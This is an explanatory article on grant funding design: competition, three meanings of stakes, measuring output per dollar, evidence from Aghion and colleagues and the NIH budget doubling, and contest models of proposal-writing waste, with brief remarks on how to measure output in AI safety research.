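# Competition, Stakes and Output per Dollar in Research Funding, and How to Measure Output in AI Safety

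## What do competition, stakes and output per dollar mean?

Governments, charities and companies distribute much of their research funding through grants, which researchers win by applying. Funders must decide how hard researchers should compete for grants and how much should depend on winning one. Economists who study science compare the options by output per dollar, which is the research results a grant programme produces divided by their cost. Funders of AI safety research, which aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, face the same choices.

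"Stakes" can refer to at least three quantities. "Output per dollar" also has more than one definition, and the same grant programme can look more than three times as productive under one as under another.

### How money reaches researchers

*Block funding* goes to an institution without a competition between projects, and the institution decides how to spend it. *Project grants* pay for particular pieces of research. English universities received £2.1 billion in block grants and £2.3 billion in competitive project grants in the financial year 2021–22, according to UKRI, the UK's main public research funder. The research part of the block grant follows a formula that rewards quality, as scored by a periodic national assessment, so universities also compete for that money, but slowly and as whole institutions. The OECD (2018), an economic policy organisation of mostly rich countries, treats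 funding instruments as a continuum, which seems more accurate than dividing them into two categories.

Most project grants come from an *open call*, a round to which anyone eligible may apply. Other researchers then usually score the proposals (peer review). The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, runs 178 standing review panels and mostly lets applicants choose their own topics (Azoulay and Li, 2022, *Scientific Grant Funding*). An open call can also fix the topic in advance. For example, ARPA-E, the American agency for high-risk energy research, found a gap in work on semiconductor materials, designed a programme around it and then invited applications.

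In *proactive grantmaking*, the funder finds or helps create a project instead of choosing among applications. The Rockefeller Foundation worked roughly this way in the 1930s. Its officers kept up a personal network, issued no open calls, used no peer review and picked projects largely at their own discretion. This approach spares researchers from writing proposals that nobody funds, but it leaves people outside the network with no obvious way in. Azoulay and Li note that the foundation's informal habits tended to reinforce the power of scientific elites.

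A *prize* pays for a result already achieved, whereas a grant pays for work still to be done. In 2006 the film company Netflix offered $1 million to any team that could reduce the prediction error of its recommendation algorithm by a set amount, and more than 2,000 teams entered. No grant programme could have paid that many teams to try. But Netflix could define winning exactly in advance and give every entrant the same data. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) gives an even clearer example of a well-defined goal, the prize announced in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles collected in 1997. A prize is hard to set up when nobody can specify success in advance. Contestants must also pay for their own work until they win, which shuts out researchers without savings or an employer willing to carry the risk.

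### Competition and the three meanings of stakes

The usual measure of competition is the *success rate*, which Berg, in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*, defines as the number of competing applications funded divided by the number reviewed in the same year. A low rate means hard competition, but a high rate can hide it, because people who expect to lose may not apply. If every researcher in a field could predict the reviewers' decisions, only future winners would apply, and the success rate would be close to 100% however scarce the money was.

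"Stakes" can mean any of the following:

- the total pot, that is, all the money in the competition;
- the size of one award;
- the share of an applicant's income that the applicant must win competitively.

Writers switch between these meanings. For instance, *The governance and performance of universities* (Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2010) measures stakes by the amount of federal funding available, but describes stakes as high when universities' funding depends more on winning.

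The distinction matters because the three can move in opposite directions, and none of them fixes how hard the competition is. Take an invented funding round in which 100 applicants seek 20 awards of $250,000. The pot is $5 million and the success rate 20%. Now double the pot and keep the awards the same size, so that there are 40 of them. If the same 100 people apply, the success rate rises to 40%: the stakes, in the first sense, have doubled and competition has become weaker. If the news attracts 250 applicants, the rate falls to 16% and competition is fiercer than before. In general

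success rate = pot ÷ (average award × number of applications),

so with awards of constant size everything turns on whether applications grow faster than the pot. Carnehl and colleagues discuss a model by Adda and Ottaviani in which either outcome can occur, depending on how merit varies among researchers. The success rate falls when exceptional researchers are common enough (technically, when the distribution of merit has a thicker upper tail than an exponential curve). That condition fits an old observation that a small minority of scientists write a large share of all papers.

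Both outcomes have occurred in the United States. Congress roughly doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, and the success rate rose somewhat while the money was growing. Within a couple of years of the doubling's end, the rate fell from above 30% to 20% or lower, because applications kept increasing after the budget stopped growing. Berg, who directed one of NIH's institutes from 2003 to 2011, adds that the institutes had spent part of the new money on team awards worth several million dollars each. These larger awards kept the success rate from rising further during the doubling. When the 2009 stimulus package enlarged the research budget again, applications grew by more than the budget and the success rate fell.

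NIH's latest annual figures show that the success rate can fall even when total funding and the average award rise. In fiscal year 2025, money for research project grants rose by 3.0% and the average award by 8.9%, to $675,426, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). But the number of new and renewed awards fell by 20.5% while applications rose by 12.9%, and the success rate fell from 18.5% to 13.0%. Part of this is due to a change in when NIH pays for grants. NIH traditionally paid for a four-year grant one year at a time, but in 2025 it paid for many more grants up front. A four-year grant paid up front takes about four times as much out of the current year's budget, so three others of the same size go unfunded. This raises the average award size even though the winner receives no more over the life of the project. Applicants' chances of winning still fell, which matters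 to anyone deciding whether to write a proposal.

Stakes can also mean the share of a laboratory's income that it must win in competition, which is separate from the size of the pot, the size of the award and the success rate. Suppose two laboratories lose the same $250,000 competition. One has a block grant that covers nine-tenths of its costs, so it postpones a project and carries on. The other relies entirely on competitive grants and has to dismiss staff. A government could double the pot and still reduce this kind of stakes if it more than doubled block funding.

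### Output per dollar

Output per dollar is a ratio, and an evaluator has to choose how to measure both the output and the dollars. Most studies measure output in papers, citations or patents. Azoulay and Li also list clinical trials, new companies and the later careers of the people a grant trained. Counting papers favours programmes that publish steadily, while counting citations favours programmes with a few large hits. With patents, the result depends on whose patents are counted. Most academic research funded by NIH and the National Science Foundation leads directly to no patent, licence or company, but more than 40% of NIH grants produce research that a private firm's patent later cites. An evaluator who counted only grantees' own patents would miss most of that connection.

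AI safety research makes the choice harder. The field includes alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluation (testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour) and governance research (studying the laws, standards and institutions that could keep AI development safe). Its results include academic papers, software that other researchers build on, test suites, informal essays that set out a new problem, private warnings to a developer and draft rules for a regulator. A programme's main output may also be trained people who do their best work elsewhere. Few of these results lead to patents and many never appear in a journal, so the standard counts leave out much of the field's output. Some results also improve capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do in general, and it is not obvious that an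 evaluator should count that improvement as a gain.

Every funder knows how much it awarded, but awards are only part of the cost in output per dollar. Applicants spend time writing proposals, including unsuccessful ones, and reviewers spend time reading them. Institutions often pay part of a project's cost too. UKRI's research councils cover up to 80% of the full cost of a project, and universities can use their block grants for the rest, so a £1 million project may appear in the council's accounts as £800,000.

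The invented round has 100 applicants and 20 awards of $250,000, which total $5.0 million. If each application takes $15,000 worth of the applicant's time, the applications cost $1.5 million, of which the 80 losers bear $1.2 million. Review costs another $0.3 million, bringing the full cost to $6.8 million. The winners write 100 papers, but 60 of those would have appeared anyway, because the winners were good researchers who had other money or would have found some. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the grant. Here it is 60 papers, so the round produced 40 more.

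| What goes into the ratio | Papers | Cost | Papers per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers, awards only | 100 | $5.0m | 20 |
| All papers, full cost | 100 | $6.8m | 14.7 |
| Additional papers, full cost | 40 | $6.8m | 5.9 |

A funder comparing two of its own calls, with similar forms and similar applicants, can use the first row. That row would mislead anyone comparing an open call with proactive grantmaking, because proactive grantmaking mainly saves the work of writing applications. A funder deciding whether to run the programme at all needs the last row, which still requires some judgement. If another funder would have paid for the 60 papers, that funder's money is now free for something else, and whatever it buys arguably belongs in the numerator.

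The counterfactual also depends on where the money goes. Shortly after the USSR collapsed, when public support for science had nearly vanished, the financier George Soros gave grants to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists. Azoulay and Li cite a study by Ganguli, which found that the grants more than doubled publications at the margin. In a well-funded field, by contrast, two teams may have the same idea, and a grant that lets one of them publish first may help that team a lot but add almost nothing to the field.

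All three figures in the table are averages. A funder with an extra $1 million needs to know the *marginal effect*, or what the next dollars would add. In the invented round, $1 million would pay for four more awards, to the applicants ranked 21st to 24th. If the first 20 winners averaged five papers each and these four would write three each, the extra million buys 12 papers instead of 20 (on the first row's accounting). If the reviewers cannot really tell the 24th applicant from the fourth, the marginal effect is about as high as the average. So the case for expanding a programme depends partly on how well its reviewers predict results.

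### Separating the effect of money from the choice of whom to fund

The invented round assumed that 60 papers would have appeared anyway, but real evaluators have to estimate that number. If they simply compared winners with losers, they would credit the grant with the effects of talent the winners already had, because reviewers try to choose the better researchers. The cleanest remedy is a lottery in which a funder screens out weak proposals and then draws winners at random from the rest, so that the two groups differ only by luck. Azoulay and Li favour such experiments but find funders surprisingly reluctant to run them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from cases where something close to luck determined the funding.

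An *instrumental variable* is an outside cause of changes in funding that is unrelated to how promising the research is. Aghion and colleagues used vacancies on the congressional committees that control federal spending. A seat typically opens because a member has died or retired, custom tends to pass it to a state that is short of seats, and the new member can then direct money to universities at home. To use invented numbers, if states that gained a seat received an extra $10 million for research and later produced 20 extra patents, the estimate would be two patents per $1 million. The estimate is valid only if the seat affected patents solely through research money. Data can make that assumption more or less plausible but cannot prove it. The estimate also applies only to the funding that changed because of the vacancies. Aghion and colleagues concede that a university might use this extra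 money well and the rest of its budget badly, or the reverse.

A *regression discontinuity* compares applicants just above the funding cut-off with those just below it. In the invented round, the applicant ranked 20th wins and the one ranked 21st loses, although the gap between their scores may be smaller than the gap between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal. Across many rounds, the two groups should be nearly alike except for the grant, so a difference in their later output is probably its effect. Howell applied this design to small firms seeking grants from the US Department of Energy and found that an early-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. When an agency sometimes funds proposals out of order, ranking above the cut-off only raises the chance of an award, and the analyst has to treat the cut-off as an instrumental variable.

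The comparison rests on borderline applicants, so it approximates the effect of slightly more money and gives no estimate for top-ranked applicants. Those who narrowly lose may also find money elsewhere or win the following year. The method then measures the effect of winning one particular round, which can be much smaller than the effect of having a grant rather than none.

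## Do universities get more from each dollar when more grant money is at stake?

The main evidence that they do comes from Aghion and colleagues, who found that extra spending by American universities led to more patents when the federal government had more money to give out through research competitions. The effect was large in a few states, such as California and Massachusetts, and close to zero in others. Researchers comparing countries have found no clear link between competitive funding and output. A study of the doubling of NIH's budget found that scientists who won grants late in the increase produced less than earlier winners.

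### Autonomy and competition as a package

Aghion and colleagues tested whether universities produce more when they both run their own affairs and have to compete for money, staff and students. A government can't easily observe how a university turns money into research, and might not understand the process if it could, so it may do better to let universities decide for themselves and make them compete. Autonomy is risky without competition, because a university may spend its money on things that nobody outside values. Competition also achieves little if a university needs permission to hire or set salaries, because it then can't do much about a rival.

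They surveyed 196 European universities, all in the top 500 of the Shanghai ranking, and 71 replied. They asked, among other things, whether the state had to approve the budget, who chose the professors and how much income came from competitive grants. The answers were so closely correlated that a single index captured most of the variation, and the same was true of American public universities. They therefore couldn't test autonomy and competition separately, so every result about "competition" in this part of the study is about autonomy and competition combined.

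European universities one standard deviation higher on the index ranked 78.5 places higher. Each extra percentage point of a European university's budget that came from competitive grants was associated with another 6.5 places. But good universities win more grants, so this pattern would appear even if competition did nothing for quality. In a comment printed with the paper by Aghion and colleagues, the economist Bas Jacobs wrote that the European correlation seemed to come mainly from Britain, which scored high on both measures, and to a lesser extent from Spain, which scored low on both. Without those two countries, the correlation might be much weaker or disappear.

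### Extra money that universities did not compete for

To study cause and effect, Aghion and colleagues used data on 27 birth cohorts, from 1947 to 1973, in each of 48 American states, which gave them 1,296 observations. For each cohort in each state, they calculated how much research universities spent per cohort member in the years when members would normally have been studying. They then counted the patents that the state's residents took out when the cohort was aged 26 to 35, including patents held by private firms, where most researchers work by the time they patent anything.

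Spending might rise in a state because its economy was already becoming more inventive. The instrument based on vacancies on the congressional appropriations committees was meant to deal with that problem. When a seat opens, each party compares each state's share of the party's committee seats with its share of the party's members in that chamber. If Florida's Democrats make up 10% of House Democrats but hold 5% of the Democratic committee seats, Florida has a gap of five percentage points. The state with the largest gap will very probably get the seat.

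Committee members keep their seats until they leave Congress, so the effects of historical accidents can last for years. Massachusetts, for example, went from supporting both parties to voting mostly Democratic. Its Republican committee members stayed on while the Democrats had to appoint colleagues from the same state, and Massachusetts ended up with far more committee seats than its population justified. Such accidents seem unlikely to affect patents except through money. The analysis also controls for how each state voted, permanent differences between states and steady trends within them.

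Committee members send money home through *earmarks*, which pay for a named project without a merit-based competition, so the extra spending in this study did not itself come from a research competition. The test of stakes is whether a university spends such money better when it also has a large pot to compete for. Aghion and colleagues thought it would, because a university that is used to preparing strong projects should do the same with other funds. This is more plausible because universities usually propose their own earmarked projects. *The Governance and Performance of Research Universities* (Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2009), an earlier version of the study, suggests in its abstract that regular competition "hones research skill". Neither version includes data on how universities prepare their projects, so there is no direct evidence for this explanation of the results.

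Before adding stakes, Aghion and colleagues estimated how the effect of an extra $1,000 of research-university spending per cohort member depended on three features of a state:

effect on patents = −0.174 + 0.029A + 0.081P + 0.247F

Here A is the index of autonomy and competition, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. P is the share of the state's research universities that are private, which averages 0.19. F is the state's proximity to the technological frontier, measured as its income per worker divided by that of the richest state, which averages 0.66. All three date from around 1960 or slightly earlier, so later success in patenting could not have caused them. On these estimates, extra spending raised patenting in about half the states. The estimated effect was 0.126 in New Jersey, while in states such as Alabama and Arkansas the money seemed to add no patents.

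### What happens when the pot grows

Aghion and colleagues measured stakes in the first of the three senses, the total pot, using the combined research and development budget of NIH, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the space agency NASA, in 2008 dollars. This budget was negligible in the 1950s, peaked at $23 billion a year in the late 1960s, fell to just over $5 billion in 1982 and then climbed to about $12 billion. The values used in the estimation average $9.8 billion, with a standard deviation of $2.6 billion. The fall and later rise make it easier to separate the budget's effect from many other influences on universities, such as rising incomes, which mostly moved in one direction.

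With S for the stakes in billions of dollars, the new estimates were:

effect on patents = −0.182 − 0.030A − 0.207P + 0.266F + S(0.0002 + 0.003A + 0.026P)

The bracket at the end gives the change in the effect for each extra $1 billion in the pot. Take a fairly rich state with autonomous public universities and as many private research universities as public ones, so that A = 1, P = 0.5 and F = 0.8. The bracket comes to 0.0162. When the pot is $10 billion, extra spending has an effect of about 0.059, and when it is $16 billion the effect is about 0.157. The same calculation gives very different answers for other kinds of state:

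| Type of state | A | P | F | Effect at $10bn | Effect at $16bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, half private, rich | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.059 | 0.157 |
| Average on all three | 0 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.006 | 0.036 |
| Average autonomy, none private, rich | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| Low autonomy, none private, average income | −1 | 0 | 0.66 | −0.004 | −0.021 |

Aghion and colleagues report that the effect more than triples in California, Massachusetts and New Jersey when the pot grows from $10 billion to $16 billion. Ratios are a little misleading when the starting value is small. The average state in the table shows a sixfold increase only because it starts from almost nothing. Its absolute gain is much smaller than that of the state in the first row. A $16 billion pot is also unusually large, about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean.

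It is hard to tell how many patents these effects represent. The notes to the results define the outcome as patents per person in the state and give a mean of 0.583, which can't be right because it would be more than one patent for every two residents. In the text, Aghion and colleagues describe the effects in standard deviations, but they calculate them by adding up the coefficients, without dividing by the standard deviation of 0.837 given in the notes.

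Output per dollar depends heavily on which unit the estimates use. If an effect of 0.157 is measured in patents per member of a birth cohort, $1 million bought 157 patents, at an implausibly low $6,400 or so each. If it is measured in patents per thousand members, $1 million bought less than a sixth of one patent. The estimates can still help in comparing states or different levels of stakes, but they aren't a reliable basis for calculating what a patent costs.

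### Which universities benefit from higher stakes?

The 0.0002 in the bracket has a standard error (a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance) of 0.001, which is five times the estimate. Yet Aghion and colleagues describe all the stakes coefficients as highly statistically significant. The other two are, at about three and nine times their standard errors. The 0.0002 could be a misprint for 0.002. If so, raising the pot from $10 billion to $16 billion would add 0.012 to the effect in every state instead of 0.001, which is still small compared with the gain of almost 0.1 in the first row of the table.

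As printed, the coefficient means that higher stakes make no detectable difference in a state with average autonomy and no private research universities. For a state with low autonomy, the formula implies that higher stakes make extra spending less productive, though that estimate is probably too imprecise to take seriously. The abstract states without qualification that universities produce more for a given expenditure when stakes are high. In his comment, Jacobs gave a narrower summary that fits the numbers better, which is that the gain is larger for more autonomous and competitive universities.

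Most of the gain depends on private universities. In the first row of the table, the private share accounts for about four-fifths of the bracket and autonomy for most of the rest. At a pot of $10 billion, which is close to the average, the two autonomy terms in the formula cancel out, so a more autonomous state gets no more patents from extra spending than a less autonomous one. Autonomy had a clear positive effect in the earlier equation, which left out stakes. This change suggests that the estimates are somewhat fragile.

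The link with private universities is even weaker when output is measured by publications instead of patents. Aghion and colleagues ran the earlier equation, without stakes, on publications in engineering, the arts and the hard sciences. In all three fields, research universities with more autonomy published more for a given increase in spending. The share of private universities had no statistically significant effect in any field, and the estimate for the hard sciences was negative. Aghion and colleagues suspected that noise in the publication counts was the cause.

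They did not repeat the stakes analysis with publications because the number of journals covered by the databases had changed over the years. Stakes also vary only from year to year, so a change in coverage could have looked like an effect of stakes. Leaving the test out was sensible, but it means the result applies only to patents. Stakes work mainly through the private share, which had no detectable effect on publications, so there is some reason to doubt that papers would show the same pattern.

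Jacobs thought patents were too narrow a measure because universities also teach and pass on knowledge that nobody writes down. Strong competition could push universities towards output that is easy to count and away from work whose quality is harder to measure, and it could weaken researchers' own motivation. He suggested that this might explain why the results were weaker for publications than for patents. If so, patents per dollar could rise while total output per dollar stayed the same or fell.

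### Could something else explain the result?

Every state faces the same federal pot in a given year, so the study's 1,296 observations contain far fewer than 1,296 separate changes in stakes. The oldest cohort reached the usual age for doctoral study around 1970, so the data cover roughly one long fall in the pot and one partial recovery. If some other national change followed a similar path and mattered more in states with many private universities, its effect would appear in the estimates as an effect of stakes.

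One candidate is the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which let American universities own patents on inventions made with federal money. It came shortly before the pot of grant money began to recover, and it could easily have helped some states more than others. The analysis allows for a steady trend in each state, but the law's effects may not have followed one. The reported standard errors account for correlation between neighbouring cohorts in the same state but not for shocks that reach similar states in the same year, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

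Aghion and colleagues raised the separate concern that the government might have put more money into competitions when it expected research to go well, which would cast doubt on the result. They had not tried to explain why the stakes rose and fell, but they thought such timing unlikely because governments know little about frontier research, which is why they run competitions. They also thought the space race with the Soviet Union, a popular explanation for the boom of the 1960s, would not affect the result much. Their argument against deliberate timing seems reasonable, but something else that affected patents could still have happened to change along with the amount of grant money.

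The measure of stakes is also fairly loose. One part of the paper describes it as a budget for merit-based grants, while the data appendix describes it as total research and development funding for the three agencies. NASA buys a lot of its research and development from companies, so the measure may include money that no university could have won. The study has no data on success rates, so it doesn't show how hard universities had to compete.

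Even a sound estimate would leave out most of what a government needs to know before increasing grant funding. An increase from $10 billion to $16 billion costs $6 billion a year. The analysis gives each cohort its own national baseline, so the estimate excludes any patents that this money produced evenly across the country. It measures only the effect on how well universities used their other money. It also omits the time that extra applicants spend on proposals.

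Aghion and colleagues nevertheless argued that a larger budget for the European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research across the European Union through competitions, would probably make universities more productive. At the time, the ERC had €7.5 billion for seven years, about a fifth of the NSF's budget. But they acknowledged that European private universities depend heavily on public money and regulation. Few of these universities therefore put the same kind of pressure on their public neighbours as private American universities do. A typical European country probably resembles the third row of the table more than the first, and in the third row more grant money makes little difference. The American estimates therefore offer only weak support for expanding the ERC, though there may be other good reasons to do so.

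### Competitive and block funding across countries

Many European governments care less about the total amount of university funding than about how to divide it between block grants and competitions. This division is closer to the third meaning of stakes, the share of income that a researcher or university must win.

In the European survey by Aghion and colleagues, competitive research grants supplied 34% of university budgets in Sweden, 21% in Britain and about 10% in Spain, against a European average of 19%. A high share doesn't seem necessary for good research. Swiss universities performed strongly in research with 18% of their money coming from these grants and 72% from core government funding. They had little control over their overall budgets or salaries, but they were largely free to choose whom to hire, and they used that freedom and their generous public funding to compete for leading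 researchers from around the world. So a university can face strong competition for staff without getting most of its income from grants.

Studies comparing funding systems have found little support for a simple rule that more competition makes research more efficient. *University research funding and publication performance* (Auranen and Nieminen, 2010) compared eight countries to see whether those with more competitive funding produced scientific publications more efficiently. The countries differed considerably in how competitive their funding was, but the study found no straightforward connection between financial incentives and efficiency. With only eight countries, a moderate effect would be hard to detect among all the other differences between them. The finding is evidence against the idea that competition reliably produces large gains, but it doesn't show that competition has no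 effect.

Nieminen (2009), in *Influence of research funding and science policy on university research performance*, reported a similar result for five rich countries between 1987 and 2006. The study also sorted countries by how the state steers its universities, and the most traditional approach, which emphasises universities' independence from the state, seemed to go with the best research performance. Aghion and colleagues also favoured independence, but in their data it always came together with competition. Nieminen's comparison suggests that independence may help even when competitive funding does not.

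In *Making academics compete for funding does not lead to better science*, a popular account of their own research, Sandström and Van den Besselaar more directly dispute that performance rises with the share of competitive funding. They also dispute that it rises with the autonomy of university managers. This second claim seems to contradict Nieminen, but the two sources use "autonomy" in different senses. Sandström and Van den Besselaar associate it with top-down management. A university can be free from the ministry while its researchers have less freedom than before, because a stronger rector now decides what they work on.

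According to Sandström and Van den Besselaar, differences in total funding account for nearly 70% of the variation between countries in highly cited research. That leaves about 30% for everything else, including the division between competitive and core funding, so a country's funding rules shouldn't be credited with results that its spending could explain. But the 70% figure is weak evidence about output per dollar, because a country that spends twice as much as its neighbour and produces twice as many highly cited papers has the same output per dollar. Funding rules could still matter for the remaining 30%, and they are all a government can change if it can't raise its budget.

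Block funding can also involve competition when a government distributes it according to past performance. Aghion and colleagues recommended national assessments of this kind as one way to make autonomous universities accountable. Geuna and Martin were less optimistic. In *University Research Evaluation and Funding* (2003), they compared evaluation methods in twelve countries in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, focusing on Britain, and concluded that the benefits may exceed the costs at first but that returns seem to diminish over time. One plausible reason is that the first assessments expose the problems that are easiest to fix, while universities still have to prepare for every later assessment. If so, a study that measured only the first few years would overestimate the system's benefits.

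These comparisons weaken the case for moving money from block grants into competitions, which Aghion and colleagues recommended for Europe. But they don't directly refute the American result, because they mostly concern publications and the share of money that universities must compete for, whereas Aghion and colleagues measured patents and the amount of grant money at stake. Having more money at stake may help even if awarding a larger share of it by competition does not.

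### The doubling of NIH's budget

NIH's budget roughly doubled between 1998 and 2003, when the youngest of the 27 cohorts was at least 25. This was a second sudden change in the grant money available, and it has the advantage that researchers can follow individual scientists instead of whole states.

In the working paper *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, Lerchenmueller (2018) studied scientists receiving their first R01. The R01 is NIH's main grant for a single research project and accounts for more than half of the agency's grant money. One group won their first R01 before the doubling and another towards its end. For each group, Lerchenmueller found similar scientists who had not yet won one, for a total of 14,547 people. He could then compare the effect of a first R01 when money was scarce with its effect when money was plentiful.

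More funding was associated with worse results. In the five years after their award, scientists who won during the boom published 14% fewer papers than the earlier comparison would predict, and those papers received 16% fewer citations. Their work was also 9% less novel, measured by new combinations of scientific content. The average R01 had grown by about $40,000 a year, or 16%. Taken at face value, these figures imply that papers per grant dollar fell by roughly a quarter (0.86 ÷ 1.16 ≈ 0.74). This rough calculation ignores any rise in the cost of doing research. After Lerchenmueller adjusted for the larger grants, the estimated falls were 20% for papers, 21% for citations and 10% for novelty.

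Lerchenmueller argues that the decline occurred because leading scientists chose safer projects, rather than because NIH ran out of good proposals and began to fund weaker ones. The decline was 1.7 to 3 times as large among the top fifth of scientists as among the rest, and leading scientists would probably have won grants in either period. A good scientist may need a bold proposal to stand out when money is scarce, but can win a grant with a less risky one that is only slightly better than average when money is plentiful.

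Like Aghion and colleagues, Lerchenmueller holds that scientists do better work when they have to compete for money. But Aghion and colleagues expect more grant money to make universities try harder, because there is more to win, while Lerchenmueller expects it to make scientists less ambitious, because winning is easier. The rise in NIH's success rate during the doubling fits his account. However, more money doesn't always make grants easier to win, so the direction of the effect may differ from one period to another.

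The NIH result also has weaknesses. The estimates compare winners with scientists who had not yet won an R01, and a richer NIH may have made it easier for those scientists to find other support. If they published more during the boom, the benefit of an R01 would seem to shrink even if winners worked just as well as before. The success rate also fell sharply soon after the doubling ended, so a scientist who won a first R01 in 2003 spent much of the five-year window facing harder competition for the next grant. Some of the lost papers may be due to that competition and the extra proposals it required, rather than to the abundance of money when the scientist won.

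## How much research time do grant competitions use up?

When competition gets harder, scientists write more proposals, which can take time away from research. In the simplest economic model of a competition, the applicants together spend almost as much on applying as the prize is worth to the winner. Surveys in Britain and Australia suggest that applicants spend much less, with their time worth about 12% to 14% of the money awarded. Some of that time also produces useful research, though it is hard to tell how much.

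### A contest between equal applicants

Suppose that n researchers compete for one prize, which is worth V to whoever wins it. Each puts some effort into an application, measured as dollars' worth of time, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of everyone's total effort. If one applicant spends x and the others together spend Y, that applicant's expected gain is

V × x ÷ (x + Y) − x.

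One more dollar of effort raises the expected prize by V × Y ÷ (x + Y)². The applicant keeps adding effort until this equals one dollar, because any further dollar would cost more than it brought in. The applicants are all alike, so they all choose the same x, and Y = (n − 1)x. Substituting this gives

x = (n − 1)V ÷ n² each, or (n − 1)V ÷ n in total.

With ten applicants and a prize of $500,000, each applicant spends $45,000 and together they spend $450,000. A one-in-ten chance of the prize is worth $50,000, so applying leaves each only $5,000 better off on average. No applicant can gain by spending less alone. One who halved their spending would save $22,500 but lose about $23,700 in expected prize money. If all ten halved their spending, their chances would stay the same and they would save $225,000 in total.

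Doubling the prize to $1 million doubles the effort, to $90,000 per applicant and $900,000 in total. But effort is still 90% of the prize, so output per dollar doesn't change if the larger award pays for twice as much research. Output per dollar falls when winning becomes more valuable to applicants but the award doesn't fund more research. Suppose the award stays at $500,000 but the applicants' jobs depend on it, so that winning is worth $750,000 to them. Their total effort rises to $675,000, which is more than the award. Requiring researchers to win a larger share of their income, the third sense of stakes, can therefore be more wasteful than making awards larger.

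Extra applicants also increase the waste, though less sharply. When 20 compete for $500,000, each spends only $23,750, but the total rises to $475,000.

Myers (2024), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, compares this contest with a random draw that takes no effort to enter. The draw is always better in this model because the applicants are identical and their effort only affects who wins. Real applicants' ideas vary in quality, and funders ask for proposals to tell them apart.

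### Proposals as signals

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, built a model in which each researcher has one idea. The ideas differ in scientific value, v, which the funder can't observe. The funder can still learn about v from a proposal, because a good idea takes less work to present convincingly than a poor one. Someone with a poor idea could write an equally strong proposal, but it would take too long to be worthwhile.

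Each researcher chooses how strong to make the proposal, given what everyone else is doing, so as to get the largest possible payoff:

payoff = (v + v₀) × chance of winning − (1 − k) × cost of the proposal.

Here v₀ is the personal reward for winning, such as prestige or promotion, and the cost is the research the applicant could have done in the same time. Writing a proposal can sharpen an idea, so applicants recover a share k of that cost, and the rest is waste.

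Suppose reviewers rank proposals perfectly and the funder has money for 15% of researchers. The 15% with the best ideas all write proposals of the same strength, just strong enough that the next researcher in line wouldn't gain by matching them. Nobody else applies. The winner with the weakest idea breaks even, while winners with better ideas reach the same strength in less time and benefit overall. If money becomes scarcer, the next researcher in line has a better idea and would work harder to win, so every winner has to write a stronger proposal.

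Gross and Bergstrom illustrate the model with ideas worth between 0.25 and 1, where poor ideas are common and good ones are rare. They chose these numbers for illustration and didn't take them from data. With perfect reviewers, their formulas give the following results per funded project:

| Share of researchers funded | Average value | Waste | Net gain | Net gain if winning also brings a personal reward of 0.25 |
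|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| 5% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.11 | −0.13 |

When funding is scarcer, the funded projects are better, but the research time wasted on proposals rises faster than the projects' value. If many researchers compete and the number of awards falls towards one, the waste approaches the whole value of the funded research. Personal rewards for winning increase the waste, because researchers work harder on their proposals but the same projects win. These rewards can make the programme a net loss for science, which couldn't happen without them because no one would give up more research than they expected to gain.

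Less accurate reviewers reduce the waste. If a panel can't tell a very good proposal from an excellent one, the best researchers have little reason to keep polishing theirs, and a competition can do some good even when it makes only one award. Gross and Bergstrom add that funders who play down the role of chance may encourage applicants to work too hard on their proposals.

Gross and Bergstrom call proposal competitions inevitably inefficient when good proposals outnumber awards, but that conclusion depends on their assumption that ideas have a maximum value. Under that assumption, when money is very scarce, all the remaining contenders have ideas close to the maximum, so it makes little difference which of them wins. If values instead have no upper limit, and only a quarter as many ideas reach each doubling of value, the same formulas give a net gain per funded project that rises by about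 73% when the share funded falls from 45% to 15%. So the case against hard competition is weaker in a field where a few ideas matter far more than the rest.

The model also depends on the best researchers writing the strongest proposals. Myers doubts that they do, because scientists talk so much about "grantsmanship" as a separate skill. If it is separate, a competition could waste just as much time and choose worse projects. Rejected applicants can also send a revised proposal to another funder, which would reduce the waste, but the model leaves this out. Gross and Bergstrom also don't compare a few large grants with many small ones, so the model doesn't show the effect of making each award larger.

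### Why a partial lottery reduces effort

Suppose a funder with money for 15% of researchers runs a partial lottery, drawing the winners at random from the 45% whose proposals meet its standard. Meeting the standard brings only a one-in-three chance of a grant, so researchers put in a third as much effort to meet it as they would if it guaranteed one. But three researchers meet the standard for each one funded, so the waste per funded project is the same as in an ordinary competition that funds 45%.

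With the numbers in the table, the random draw would lower the average value of a funded project from 0.81 to 0.66, but it would also reduce the waste from 0.63 to 0.38, so the net gain would rise from 0.18 to 0.28. Whether the random draw is better overall depends on how much better the best ideas are. In the example with no upper limit, it would pass over too many exceptional projects, and the ordinary competition would do better.

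How much a lottery saves also depends on its design. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, expect savings if applicants can enter with a short outline, but little or none if the funder uses chance only to settle borderline cases, because everyone still has to write a full application. Under the model, such a tie-break would probably save little for another reason: most applicants would still be trying to finish clearly above the line.

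Shorter forms alone may not save much time either. Gross and Bergstrom report that after Australia's main health research funder halved the length of its application in 2014, researchers spent more time on proposals. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation switched to two-stage applications, but this didn't reduce the total workload much. Both cases fit the idea that applicants' effort depends on how much winning is worth and how many awards there are, though two cases are not much evidence.

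Gross and Bergstrom also suggest rewarding completed research or letting programme officers scout for promising projects. Either would replace some proposal writing with work that has more direct value, but both tend to favour already successful people, and scouting can also create new barriers for outsiders.

### What applications cost in practice

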